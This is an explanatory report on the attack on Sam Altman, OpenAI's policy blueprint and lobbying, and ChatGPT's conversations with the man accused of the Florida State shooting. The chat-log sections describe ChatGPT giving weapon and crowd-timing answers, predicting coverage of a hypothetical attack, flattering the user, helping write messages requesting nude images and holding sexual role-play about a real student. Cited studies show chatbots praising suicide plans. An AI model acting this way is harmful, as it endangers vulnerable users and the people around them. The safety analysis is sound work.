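Altman wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to "a huge mess for the company". He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation", said he had made many other mistakes, and apologised to people he had hurt.

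These are admissions about temperament and management. Altman wrote that he had handled the conflict with the board badly, but he did not admit misleading it, and he described OpenAI's quarrels as "personal disagreements between well-meaning people". Like Altman, Farrow traces the behaviour to conflict aversion, but he and Marantz describe a man who avoids conflict by telling people things that aren't true.

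Altman also defended his record, less than three weeks before the trial. He was proud of refusing Musk the "unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI". He compared the struggle for control of AI to the "Ring of Power", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

Altman began the post with the attack and the profile. He did not name the profile, but wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". The day before the attack, someone had told him that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He wrote that he had brushed this aside, but was now awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He added that fear of AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Fortune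 reported.

### The attack and the prosecution

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of the attack. The most detailed account is an affidavit by an FBI agent, Alexis Villalobos, filed with the *Criminal Complaint* (2026). According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses, both owned by Altman, at about 3:37 a.m., and it set fire to the top of a driveway gate.

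At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. In the second, he wrote about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in case Altman survived.

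Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.) Craig Missakian, who heads the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, said in the office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

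On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, one of the state charges (Associated Press, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told the court that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, Courthouse News reported.

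According to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), police were trying in June to identify a young woman who had telephoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf and who they thought might be an accomplice. The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s SF home* (2026). Reports of that hearing's outcome are hard to find.

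In a second incident early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two people aged 23 and 25, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Did the profile put Altman in danger?

Altman's post persuaded some readers that it had, or at least that the tone of the debate had. The blogger who disliked the profile had scrapped a draft criticizing it, but published the draft after the two incidents because "the rhetoric around AI is too extreme".

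The newsletter Stranger Than took the opposite view. It condemned the attack outright but argued that the attack gives reporters no reason to go softer on powerful people. Altman calls AI the most powerful tool in history and says that control of it "cannot be too concentrated", so by his own reasoning, how he runs OpenAI is a public matter.

The timing is the only evidence for a link to the profile, and the exact dates weaken it. By Maxwell's account, Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day the profile went online. For the article to have prompted the journey, he would have had to read it and travel from Texas the same day. He could have read it later, in the hotel, and been encouraged by it. But Villalobos does not mention the profile, and the document she describes concerns extinction and a list of AI executives and investors, with nothing about Altman's honesty.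 The omission isn't conclusive, because she included only what she needed to justify an arrest.

Altman used to voice the fear in the document himself, when he was recruiting researchers and raising money for a safety-minded laboratory. If public warnings about AI can share the blame for a firebomb, so can his old blog posts. It seems fairer to blame none of these warnings. Describing a danger, or reporting that a chief executive's colleagues distrust him, is very different from telling people to attack him. The person who threw the bottle is responsible for the attack, subject to whatever the courts decide about his state of mind.

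### One man's character, or too much power for anyone?

Some readers concluded from the profile that OpenAI has the wrong chief executive. *Daring Fireball* thought the reporters had reached no firm verdict on whether Altman is generally honest, but found it "unambiguous that he's not a man of great integrity", which it thinks the job requires. According to the profile, several executives connected to OpenAI had a replacement in mind, Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart before joining OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Simo had privately said Altman might eventually step down, which she disputes.

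The other conclusion is that nobody should have this much power without outside checks. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argued that the industry will want the same scale, speed and freedom from the public interest "no matter who wears the industry crown". Farrow sometimes leans this way too. He said that in 2023 people in AI had not yet decided whether to hold their leaders to a higher standard than other executives. He thinks Altman's return helped settle the question in favour of the ordinary standard, and that the companies are now in something of a race to the bottom on safety.

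In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of Altman, thought the profile vindicated his criticism. He also asked whether Altman alone should decide whether to release a model that could enable a biological weapon or a huge cyberattack, and he called for outside review. That question would matter just as much if OpenAI's chief executive were scrupulously honest.

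The structural argument is the stronger of the two, since it would hold even if every anonymous source in the profile were wrong. But character still matters, because directors and regulators learn most of what they know about a company from the people who run it, and their oversight is only as good as that information. Toner and her colleagues on the old board made this complaint about Altman. They objected to his resistance to oversight as well as his lack of honesty, and each fault would make the other worse.

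OpenAI had already tried a strong formal check on its chief executive, a nonprofit board that could dismiss him and had no duty to maximise profit. When the board fired Altman in 2023, staff and investors overturned the decision. A better-prepared board might have prevailed, but the legal right to fire Altman had little effect without the support of the people who could quit or withhold money.

Altman was still chief executive when the Musk trial ended six weeks after the profile appeared, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI remained on course for what could be one of the largest share listings in history. His staying in the post doesn't show whether the directors looked into the allegations privately. The inquiry after his 2023 firing produced no written report, and a second review could also leave outsiders nothing to read.

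## What did OpenAI's blueprint ask for, and does its lobbying match it?

OpenAI's blueprint contains 20 ideas, 11 about the economy and 9 about the safety of AI systems. OpenAI argues in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* that markets usually spread prosperity well enough when left alone, but that governments have to do more when a technology brings risks that existing institutions can't manage.

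### Taxes, a public fund and a shorter week

In the United States, taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, the federal pension system. If AI takes over more paid work, those taxes will bring in less while profits and share prices rise. OpenAI therefore suggested taxing capital more heavily. The options quoted in Fortune (2026) include "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", more tax on corporate income, special measures on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps taxes on automated labour. OpenAI wrote that policymakers "could" do these things, which is a weaker commitment than "should".

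The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. AI companies would supply part of the starting money. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compared it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

OpenAI also wants governments to make sure existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, can cope with large numbers of people. Governments would agree in advance on a package of temporary help, such as cash, training vouchers and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into worse-paid jobs. This help would start automatically once AI had disrupted employment beyond a set threshold, and end as conditions improved. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, a critique for the free-market Competitive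 Enterprise Institute, asked how often government programmes really phase out.

For people who keep their jobs, OpenAI proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week at full pay. According to the passage NDTV quoted, output and service would have to stay level during the trial. Employers would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both.

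The safety ideas include "model containment playbooks", which are response plans for dangerous AI systems that people can no longer control. One scenario is a system that acts on its own and can copy itself. Switching off one machine wouldn't stop it, so companies and governments would need to know beforehand who does what.

### Who would have to act

Most of the economic ideas would require action by governments but nothing specific from OpenAI. Congress would have to change the taxes, create the fund and pay for the safety nets. Some would also help OpenAI's business. The company wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, which would bring it customers, and to expand the electricity grid faster, which would help power its data centres.

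Other ideas would cost OpenAI money or limit what it can do if they became law. The taxes would fall on its profits and its shareholders' gains, and the fund would need contributions from companies like it. The most capable models would need audits before and after release, and companies would tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses. But OpenAI described the audits as preparation for a future when a few models pose national security risks, so it's unclear whether any model on sale in April would have needed one.

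OpenAI could have carried out several of the ideas on its own. As an employer, it could try the 32-hour week. It could also set up the "mechanisms for public input" that it recommends for deciding how AI systems should behave. It urged AI companies to adopt governance structures that build in accountability to the public, such as the public benefit corporation, which OpenAI had already become.

OpenAI itself promised little for a company with $2 billion in monthly revenue. It offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in API credits (prepaid use of its models), and a workshop in Washington.

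### The case for taking it seriously

OpenAI invited governments to tax its owners more, which companies rarely do, and it did so ahead of a possible share listing. A listing would make it easier for early investors and employees to sell their shares, and they would owe capital gains tax on their profits. At least one of those investors, Vinod Khosla, holds similar views. He told Fortune (2026) that AI would shift income from labour to capital, and he has argued that it could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030.

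The proposal also annoyed people OpenAI had reason to please in a Republican-run Washington. Crews objected that the new taxes would prop up welfare programmes he thinks need dismantling, and that the whole plan would entangle government with a few dominant companies. This opposition suggests that OpenAI wasn't only trying to flatter the party in power.

Several specialists gave the blueprint credit. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, quoted Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations technology office. She said that most governments still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural economic change, and that the document deserved attention "as an agenda-setting exercise". But she said OpenAI has the most at stake in the debate and shouldn't also be the one to end it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes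 A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was also wary of the company's motives but found the blueprint "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything governments had produced.

OpenAI gave up little by proposing the taxes, because its owners were unlikely to have to pay them soon. A company owes no corporate income tax in a year when it has no profit, and the Trump administration was trying to reduce the rules on AI.

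### "Regulatory nihilism" and the "policymercial"

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, based his criticism on that political reality. He wrote on X that the ideas amount to fundamental changes in society and won't emerge by themselves. "On that read," he went on, "this is comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." He seems to have meant that a company can talk about a distant new social contract while nobody passes the modest rules that are possible now. Leicht also said the AI industry could improve matters by putting its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda.

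Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, agreed that OpenAI deserved credit for "putting this on paper", but said senators had heard most of it in nine AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024. She thinks the mechanisms for carrying out the ideas are missing.

The harshest review, Salvaggio's *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026), defines a policymercial as "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". His best example is the section on "AI-first entrepreneurs", which asks policymakers to help workers start companies by letting AI handle the overheads. That does read like an advertisement for ChatGPT. He also points out that a wealth fund invested in AI companies would tie citizens' income to the industry's success. Voters and politicians would then have a reason to be lenient with the industry, though the same is true of any government that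 depends on revenue from oil or tobacco.

Salvaggio is less persuasive when he objects to governments taking on safety research that OpenAI used to do. He cites the superalignment team, which OpenAI gave far less computing power than it had promised. That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's promises, but also to want public bodies to do the research.

### OpenAI's record on AI bills

The profile accuses Altman of welcoming regulation in public while OpenAI lobbied against it. The best evidence is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required outside audits of the most capable models, incident reports, safety protocols before release and protection for whistleblowers. It would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Altman had asked Congress for similar risk controls, Salvaggio writes, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and then lobbied Governor Gavin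 Newsom to veto it, which he did. Like the bill, the blueprint calls for audits, incident reports and wider access to AI.

Salvaggio himself suggests an innocent explanation, that OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules, or to their details. He also says OpenAI tried to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have increased oversight of companies building high-risk systems. He doesn't say which parts, so readers can't tell from his essay alone whether OpenAI was resisting regulation or arguing over its wording.

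Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the blueprint's ideas on audits and incident reports but criticized how OpenAI had treated bills containing them. He accused it of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's later AI transparency law, while legislators were debating it. He also alleged that OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to go after critics, including Encode.

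Calvin also complained about Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the committee's biggest donor. His donations aren't company policy, but Goldman reported that people consider Chris Lehane a force behind the committee, and Lehane runs the OpenAI global affairs department that wrote the blueprint.

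Eleven days after the blueprint came out, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI was backing a bill to limit AI companies' liability. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for harm caused by its model if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. PPC Land called OpenAI's support a notable shift, since the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

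Two law professors told Munis that this asked very little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that fault doesn't usually matter in law when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

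Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains from looking more responsible, but the professors described the shield in similar terms. The shield would not have covered an attack like the one at Florida State, which had far fewer than 100 victims.

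None of the 20 ideas, as OpenAI summarised them, mentions legal liability, so supporting SB 3444 didn't contradict the blueprint's text, but it fit poorly with what the blueprint said about accountability. On 2 June OpenAI appeared to take a different position. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for a federal law, stated that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". OpenAI could reply that SB 3444 never offered blanket protection because it set conditions. Khan (2026), who annotated the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, called the phrase a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves open what a developer must do to avoid liability.

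The June proposal is much more concrete than the blueprint. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. This went further than the White House's executive order of the same week, which relied on voluntary checks. But the centre could only recommend changes, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan pointed out that this would make the requirement weakest when the centre was busiest. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

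OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same severe risks. Khan warned that Congress could do this quickly, while the methods for testing models would take years to develop. California would lose a law already in force, with penalties, before anything replaced it. OpenAI would leave other subjects, including the protection of young people, to the states, but Khan expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins.

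The profile's charge fits OpenAI's conduct in 2024 well. It needs narrowing by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was asking for mandatory tests and outside audits and praising the state laws it wanted Congress to build on. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois, including the New York law whose author Leading the Future had campaigned against. OpenAI now accepts rules requiring it to disclose what it does. It has been much less willing to let a regulator stop a release, and it supported SB 3444, which would have kept many victims of a catastrophe from suing.

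### What became of the ideas

OpenAI said on 9 June that it had received more than 400 responses to the blueprint and had closed the inbox. It was still reviewing possible grant recipients and named none. Incident reporting is also part of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. SB 1047 included the idea two years earlier, so the blueprint deserves little credit for it. The taxes, automatic safety nets and shorter week do not appear to have become bills, and there is no sign that OpenAI has tried a 32-hour week with its own staff.

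The wealth fund proposal went furthest. In early June, President Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans a stake in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). No legal mechanism for such a transfer existed. A month later, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described early talks about OpenAI's offer. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

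Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed stake at 1% to 5% and reported that the company had been discussing the plan with White House officials for more than a year. If so, OpenAI was already in talks over the fund when it publicly called the idea "early and exploratory".

At the March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. Prospect noted that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the stake would replace less than 0.5% of one year's pay. Other companies' shares would add to that, and all of the shares might rise in value or, as Fortune (2026) pointed out about Sanders's plan, fall. Owning shares would not by itself make AI companies pay for the jobs they disrupt.

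Prospect suspected that the fund was intended to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". No published evidence shows that OpenAI asked for lighter rules in return. Even without such a request, there would be a conflict of interest, because a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever its regulators' actions lowered the share price.

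## What did ChatGPT tell the man accused of the Florida State shooting?

The chat logs that reporters and lawyers have quoted show that ChatGPT answered Phoenix Ikner's questions about guns, past school shootings, news coverage and crowds at the student union. It gave many of those answers on the morning of the attack. The quoted messages don't show him telling ChatGPT that he planned to hurt anyone else, or ChatGPT urging him to do it. James Uthmeier says ChatGPT was advising people on how to kill, and OpenAI says it was answering factual questions, but neither description fits every exchange.

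### How the logs became public

Prosecutors had the logs long before the public knew about them. They listed more than 270 ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI photos as exhibits in a filing dated 31 July 2025, WBBJ reported. Evidence that Florida prosecutors hand to the defence generally becomes a public record, and by April 2026 several newsrooms had the logs. WCTV reported on them first, according to WLRN (2026). WKMG, an Orlando station, obtained thousands of conversations through a public records request and described them in *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

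Jack Campbell, the state attorney prosecuting Ikner, has declined to discuss individual messages before the trial. In WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, he compared reading a suspect's chatbot records to reading a diary, and said investigators rely on warrants and subpoenas.

The most detailed account comes from the Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site whose April article Orlando Weekly republished. The Phoenix reviewed more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, over 30 a day, from March 2024 to the last minutes before the shooting. News4JAX (2026) gave the same total. In April, the Phoenix wrote that the state attorney's office had supplied the messages, but in May, in an article on News From The States, it wrote that Robert Morales's family had supplied them. The family was preparing to sue OpenAI, but other newsrooms got the logs from prosecutors,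 so their authenticity doesn't depend on the family.

Prosecutors have put only a small part of this material into evidence, a little over 200 messages according to Michigan Public, and the press has also quoted selectively. The people who chose these messages already knew about the shooting, and the pattern is much easier to see in their selection than it would have been among thousands of messages about homework and haircuts.

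It isn't publicly clear which model wrote the answers. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), criticizes GPT-4o and mentions a preview of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI launched in February 2025, but its account of the conversations doesn't name a model. GPT-4o is more likely because it was ChatGPT's standard model for most of the period.

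Madison Askins, who was wounded in the shooting, blames the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". But OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting, so it can't have affected anything Ikner read.

### From homework to the student union

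Ikner asked ChatGPT almost daily about subjects such as homework, relationships, clothes and losing weight. Several times a month he uploaded photographs of himself or his clothes and asked whether he looked fat or ugly and what to wear. He also talked to it about video games, Christianity, and what would have happened if the Confederacy or Nazi Germany had won.

From late March 2024 he also wrote about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes said it couldn't diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor. WKMG found that at other times its replies read more like web search results. Accounts differ on how often it pointed him to a crisis line. WCTV found at least one mention of the national hotline, while Joshi counts two standard hotline replies to numerous questions.

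Political violence came up repeatedly in 2024. He asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and one of his questions was "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" In March 2025 he asked what terrorism is and how it relates to mass shootings, and then about the attacks at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech. According to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, he and ChatGPT also discussed a 2014 shooting at Florida State. The lawsuit alleges that at various times he uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked.

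On the night of 16 April he wrote that God had given up on him. The next morning he expressed suicidal thoughts again. He asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, when the last school shooting had been, and why it had not been on television. At 9:27 a.m. he asked how many victims it usually takes to get media coverage. About a minute later he asked whether a particular number at FSU would be enough.

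Orlando Weekly reported that, over about two hours, ChatGPT answered the accused man's questions about guns and about when the student union was busiest. He also asked whether school shooters are usually convicted and what kind of prison they go to. His last question, at 11:54, three minutes before the shooting began, was about making a shotgun ready to fire. ChatGPT explained how and offered to adapt the answer if his shotgun was a different model.

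Sources disagree on part of the order of Ikner's questions that morning. WKMG puts the question about the country's reaction first. Florida's civil complaint of 1 June, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), puts it after the questions about the union and ammunition. If WKMG is right, ChatGPT answered the gun questions after Ikner had raised the idea of a shooting at his own university.

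### Was it advice?

On 9 April, Uthmeier said only that ChatGPT "may likely have been used to assist" the gunman, The Washington Times reported. On 21 April, after prosecutors had initially reviewed the logs, he said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when to find more people on campus. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

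Kate Waters, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told NPR that ChatGPT had "provided factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" on the internet. She said it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI gave the Associated Press almost the same statement in May, according to PBS. Neither statement addresses the exchanges individually.

OpenAI's defense works well for the question about the student union. Ikner asked when the building was busiest, and ChatGPT named a period of the day, then added another he hadn't asked about. Uthmeier describes this as advice on when to go to encounter more people, but Ikner's question, as quoted, gave no purpose. OpenAI's claim that the information was available elsewhere is surely true, since any student who ate lunch there would have known it. The shooting did take place within the period ChatGPT had named.

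Uthmeier said that ChatGPT advised Ikner on what type of gun to use, which goes further than the published messages. The exchanges Joshi describes are mostly about guns Ikner could already get from his stepmother, and most of the answers read like an owner's manual, which supports OpenAI. But in a reply warning him about ammunition, ChatGPT also asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" It offered to recommend a suitable firearm, though none of the published messages shows Ikner accepting. Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT discussed how deadly certain gunshot wounds are. She gives no date for that exchange, and it may have been about suicide, which Ikner often wrote about.

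OpenAI's account is weakest on ChatGPT's answers about news coverage. Florida alleges that Ikner asked how many people he would "need to kill to become notorious". In the wording the Phoenix published, he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media, which is less explicit. ChatGPT first described how news organisations tend to choose stories. When he followed up about a shooting at FSU, it told him that one with the number of victims he described "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". The general description was probably available online, but the second answer was a prediction about his hypothetical attack, so the term "factual response" doesn't fit it well.

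Florida and the reporters disagree about which gun the last exchange was about. The state alleges that minutes before the shooting ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun that killed Morales and Chabba. According to WCTV, the Phoenix and Joshi's complaint, the last question was about the shotgun. The shotgun failed to fire, so if they are right, the last answer did not help the gunman shoot anyone. Florida repeatedly cites Joshi's complaint and took much of its account of the conversations from it, so where the two filings agree, they don't count as separate evidence.

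"Advised" can mean supplying information or recommending a course of action. It is also a legal term, and Jacksonville Today's *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026) reported that prosecutors were reviewing whether ChatGPT had aided, abetted or advised a crime. ChatGPT supplied information, but none of the published messages shows it recommending an attack.

### Four claims that people often merge

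The evidence **that Ikner used ChatGPT** is very strong. After the shooting, OpenAI found an account "believed to be associated with the suspect" and gave the police information about it. Prosecutors list the conversations as evidence against him. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet considered who typed the messages.

Both sides accept that ChatGPT gave the accused man facts, but they disagree about whether that matters. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the answers were too basic for OpenAI to deserve legal blame. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that ChatGPT gave him secret knowledge, but a chatbot can also help by saving time.

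Two specialists who assess threats of violence spoke to Mother Jones (2026) about other cases. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, said vulnerable people can now put together a plan "in just a few minutes" that they could not have assembled by themselves. The other, an unnamed specialist with psychiatric expertise, said technical answers give insecure people a feeling of power. The questions Ikner asked that morning are consistent with this, but his messages don't show how the answers made him feel.

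Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged Ikner's delusions" and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. In her account of the conversations, she quotes several of ChatGPT's answers at length, but none of them praises violence or urges him to commit it. Elsewhere she alleges that ChatGPT provided "what he viewed as encouragement", which is a claim about how he interpreted its words.

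The logs do contain plenty of encouragement in a looser sense. ChatGPT flattered him, helped him write to girls, and answered warmly when he wrote that he was struggling with his mental health. Three days before the shooting, it took part in sexual role-play about a real student who had blocked him on social media. OpenAI can truthfully say that none of this promoted violence. But ChatGPT fell short of the company's description of it as a tool built to understand people's intent, because WCTV found no sign that it ever confronted him about his suicidal thoughts or his questions about guns and the campus.

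*Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* makes the strongest claim that the attack depended on ChatGPT, alleging that Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without its help. The logs can't prove this, and the known facts suggest otherwise. The guns came from his stepmother, he was a student who knew the campus, and people carried out mass shootings for decades before chatbots existed.

It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that ChatGPT brought the attack forward or made it deadlier. WKMG wrote that the question about the country's reaction "appears to set off a plan". That is a guess based on the order of events. The accused man had been asking about school shootings a month earlier and may have decided before he typed anything that morning. One specialist told Mother Jones that individual cases don't necessarily prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers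 usually have many influences. The advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety has nevertheless cited the FSU case in a report claiming that chatbots are making mass shootings worse, according to 1250 WHNZ's *AI Report* (2026).

### How a chatbot can miss the pattern

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" when any thinking human would have.

A language model writes each reply from the text it receives at that moment, which usually includes the current conversation. It receives only selected details from earlier conversations, through a memory feature. Joshi notes that ChatGPT remembered Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity. A saved fact like that is little help in detecting a gradual change in what a user asks about.

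The logs clearly show ChatGPT losing context on another subject. In September 2024 Ikner told ChatGPT he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl, and it told him this was illegal. In March 2025 he mentioned a long-distance girlfriend without giving her age, and ChatGPT helped him write messages asking for nude pictures. The Phoenix thought ChatGPT had either lost track of the girl's age or treated the girlfriend as a different person.

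Missing context doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's answers on the last morning, though. Ikner didn't mention a shooting when he asked about a number of victims "at fsu", but ChatGPT did in its answer, so it must have had his previous question to work from. In that exchange, at least, ChatGPT had the evidence and handled it badly.

A system that judges each question separately will nearly always find an innocent explanation. Hunters ask how guns work, journalists ask about coverage of shootings, and students ask when the union is crowded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in ten million is planning an attack, and that an attacker is ten times as likely as any other user to ask a certain question. After one such question, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about one in a million. After six different questions of that kind, it is about one in eleven, but a system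 that judges each separately would still estimate one in a million. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which real ones aren't, because someone who has just watched the news may ask several.

In an August 2025 post that Askins quotes, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. As an example, it described a chatbot that gives a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

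Researchers have begun to test for this by scoring whole conversations instead of single questions. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), simulated users in crisis talked to companion chatbots for 20 turns. One user, playing an elderly widow, described her preparations for suicide over three consecutive turns, and the chatbot praised them. It never named the danger or offered a crisis line. In another conversation, a content filter intervened only at turn 18, despite explicit planning throughout, and the conversation resumed at turn 19. Those tests concerned self-harm, and the users stated their intentions openly. Ikner's questions about shootings were less explicit, so a chatbot that misses the danger in those tests can't be expected to recognize it in his questions.

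Two other studies deal with violence against other people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) sets out rules for labelling real conversations. It counts a reply as facilitating violence if the reply supplies methods or guidance for it, even when the user has not clearly stated a plan. By that definition, ChatGPT could have facilitated violence even if OpenAI is right that it encouraged nothing. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores a model's reply at a chosen point in a conversation. In one of its examples, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano steered the user towards lawful, non-violent steps at turn 6. In another, Grok 4's reply at turn 13 scored as facilitating violence. These examples don't show how often either model behaves that way.

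A reporter's experiment suggests that the problem persisted beyond the model Ikner used. On 14 April 2026, almost a year after the shooting, the reporter opened a free ChatGPT account and simulated planning a mass shooting for about 20 minutes. Mother Jones (2026) reported that ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive help and continued as the signs of violent intent increased, before refusing. This was one conversation with a determined tester, but he made his purpose far more obvious than Ikner had.

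Making chatbots more suspicious would lead them to refuse more innocent people. If each person refused had a one in eleven chance of planning an attack, ten of every eleven would be innocent. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests for this error with users whose first request sounds dangerous but whose purpose is harmless, and checks whether a model becomes helpful as they explain themselves. A good model should, but someone planning an attack can offer the same reassuring explanations.

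Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote an open letter in February 2026, after another ChatGPT user committed a mass shooting in Canada. In the letter, quoted by Mother Jones, she acknowledged that someone could be about to turn violent without ever telling ChatGPT whom they meant to attack, how or when. Ikner's messages touched on all three on the same morning, but in separate questions and never as a stated plan.

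## Why did Florida investigate OpenAI, and can a company be charged for a chatbot's answers?

Florida can charge a company with a crime, and it can punish someone who helps commit a murder as if they had committed it themselves. In both cases, prosecutors have to prove what a person knew or wanted. The main obstacle to the prosecution that James Uthmeier has been considering since April 2026 is that no published evidence shows anyone at OpenAI knew of Phoenix Ikner's alleged plan before the shooting.

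### From a general inquiry to a criminal one

Uthmeier's announcement on 9 April covered the shooting as well as harm to children, self-harm and OpenAI's handling of data. He treated the data as a national security matter. The Star's *Florida AG opens probe into OpenAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026) reported his concern that the company's data and technology could fall "into the hands of America's enemies, such as the Chinese Communist Party". He did not say this had already happened.

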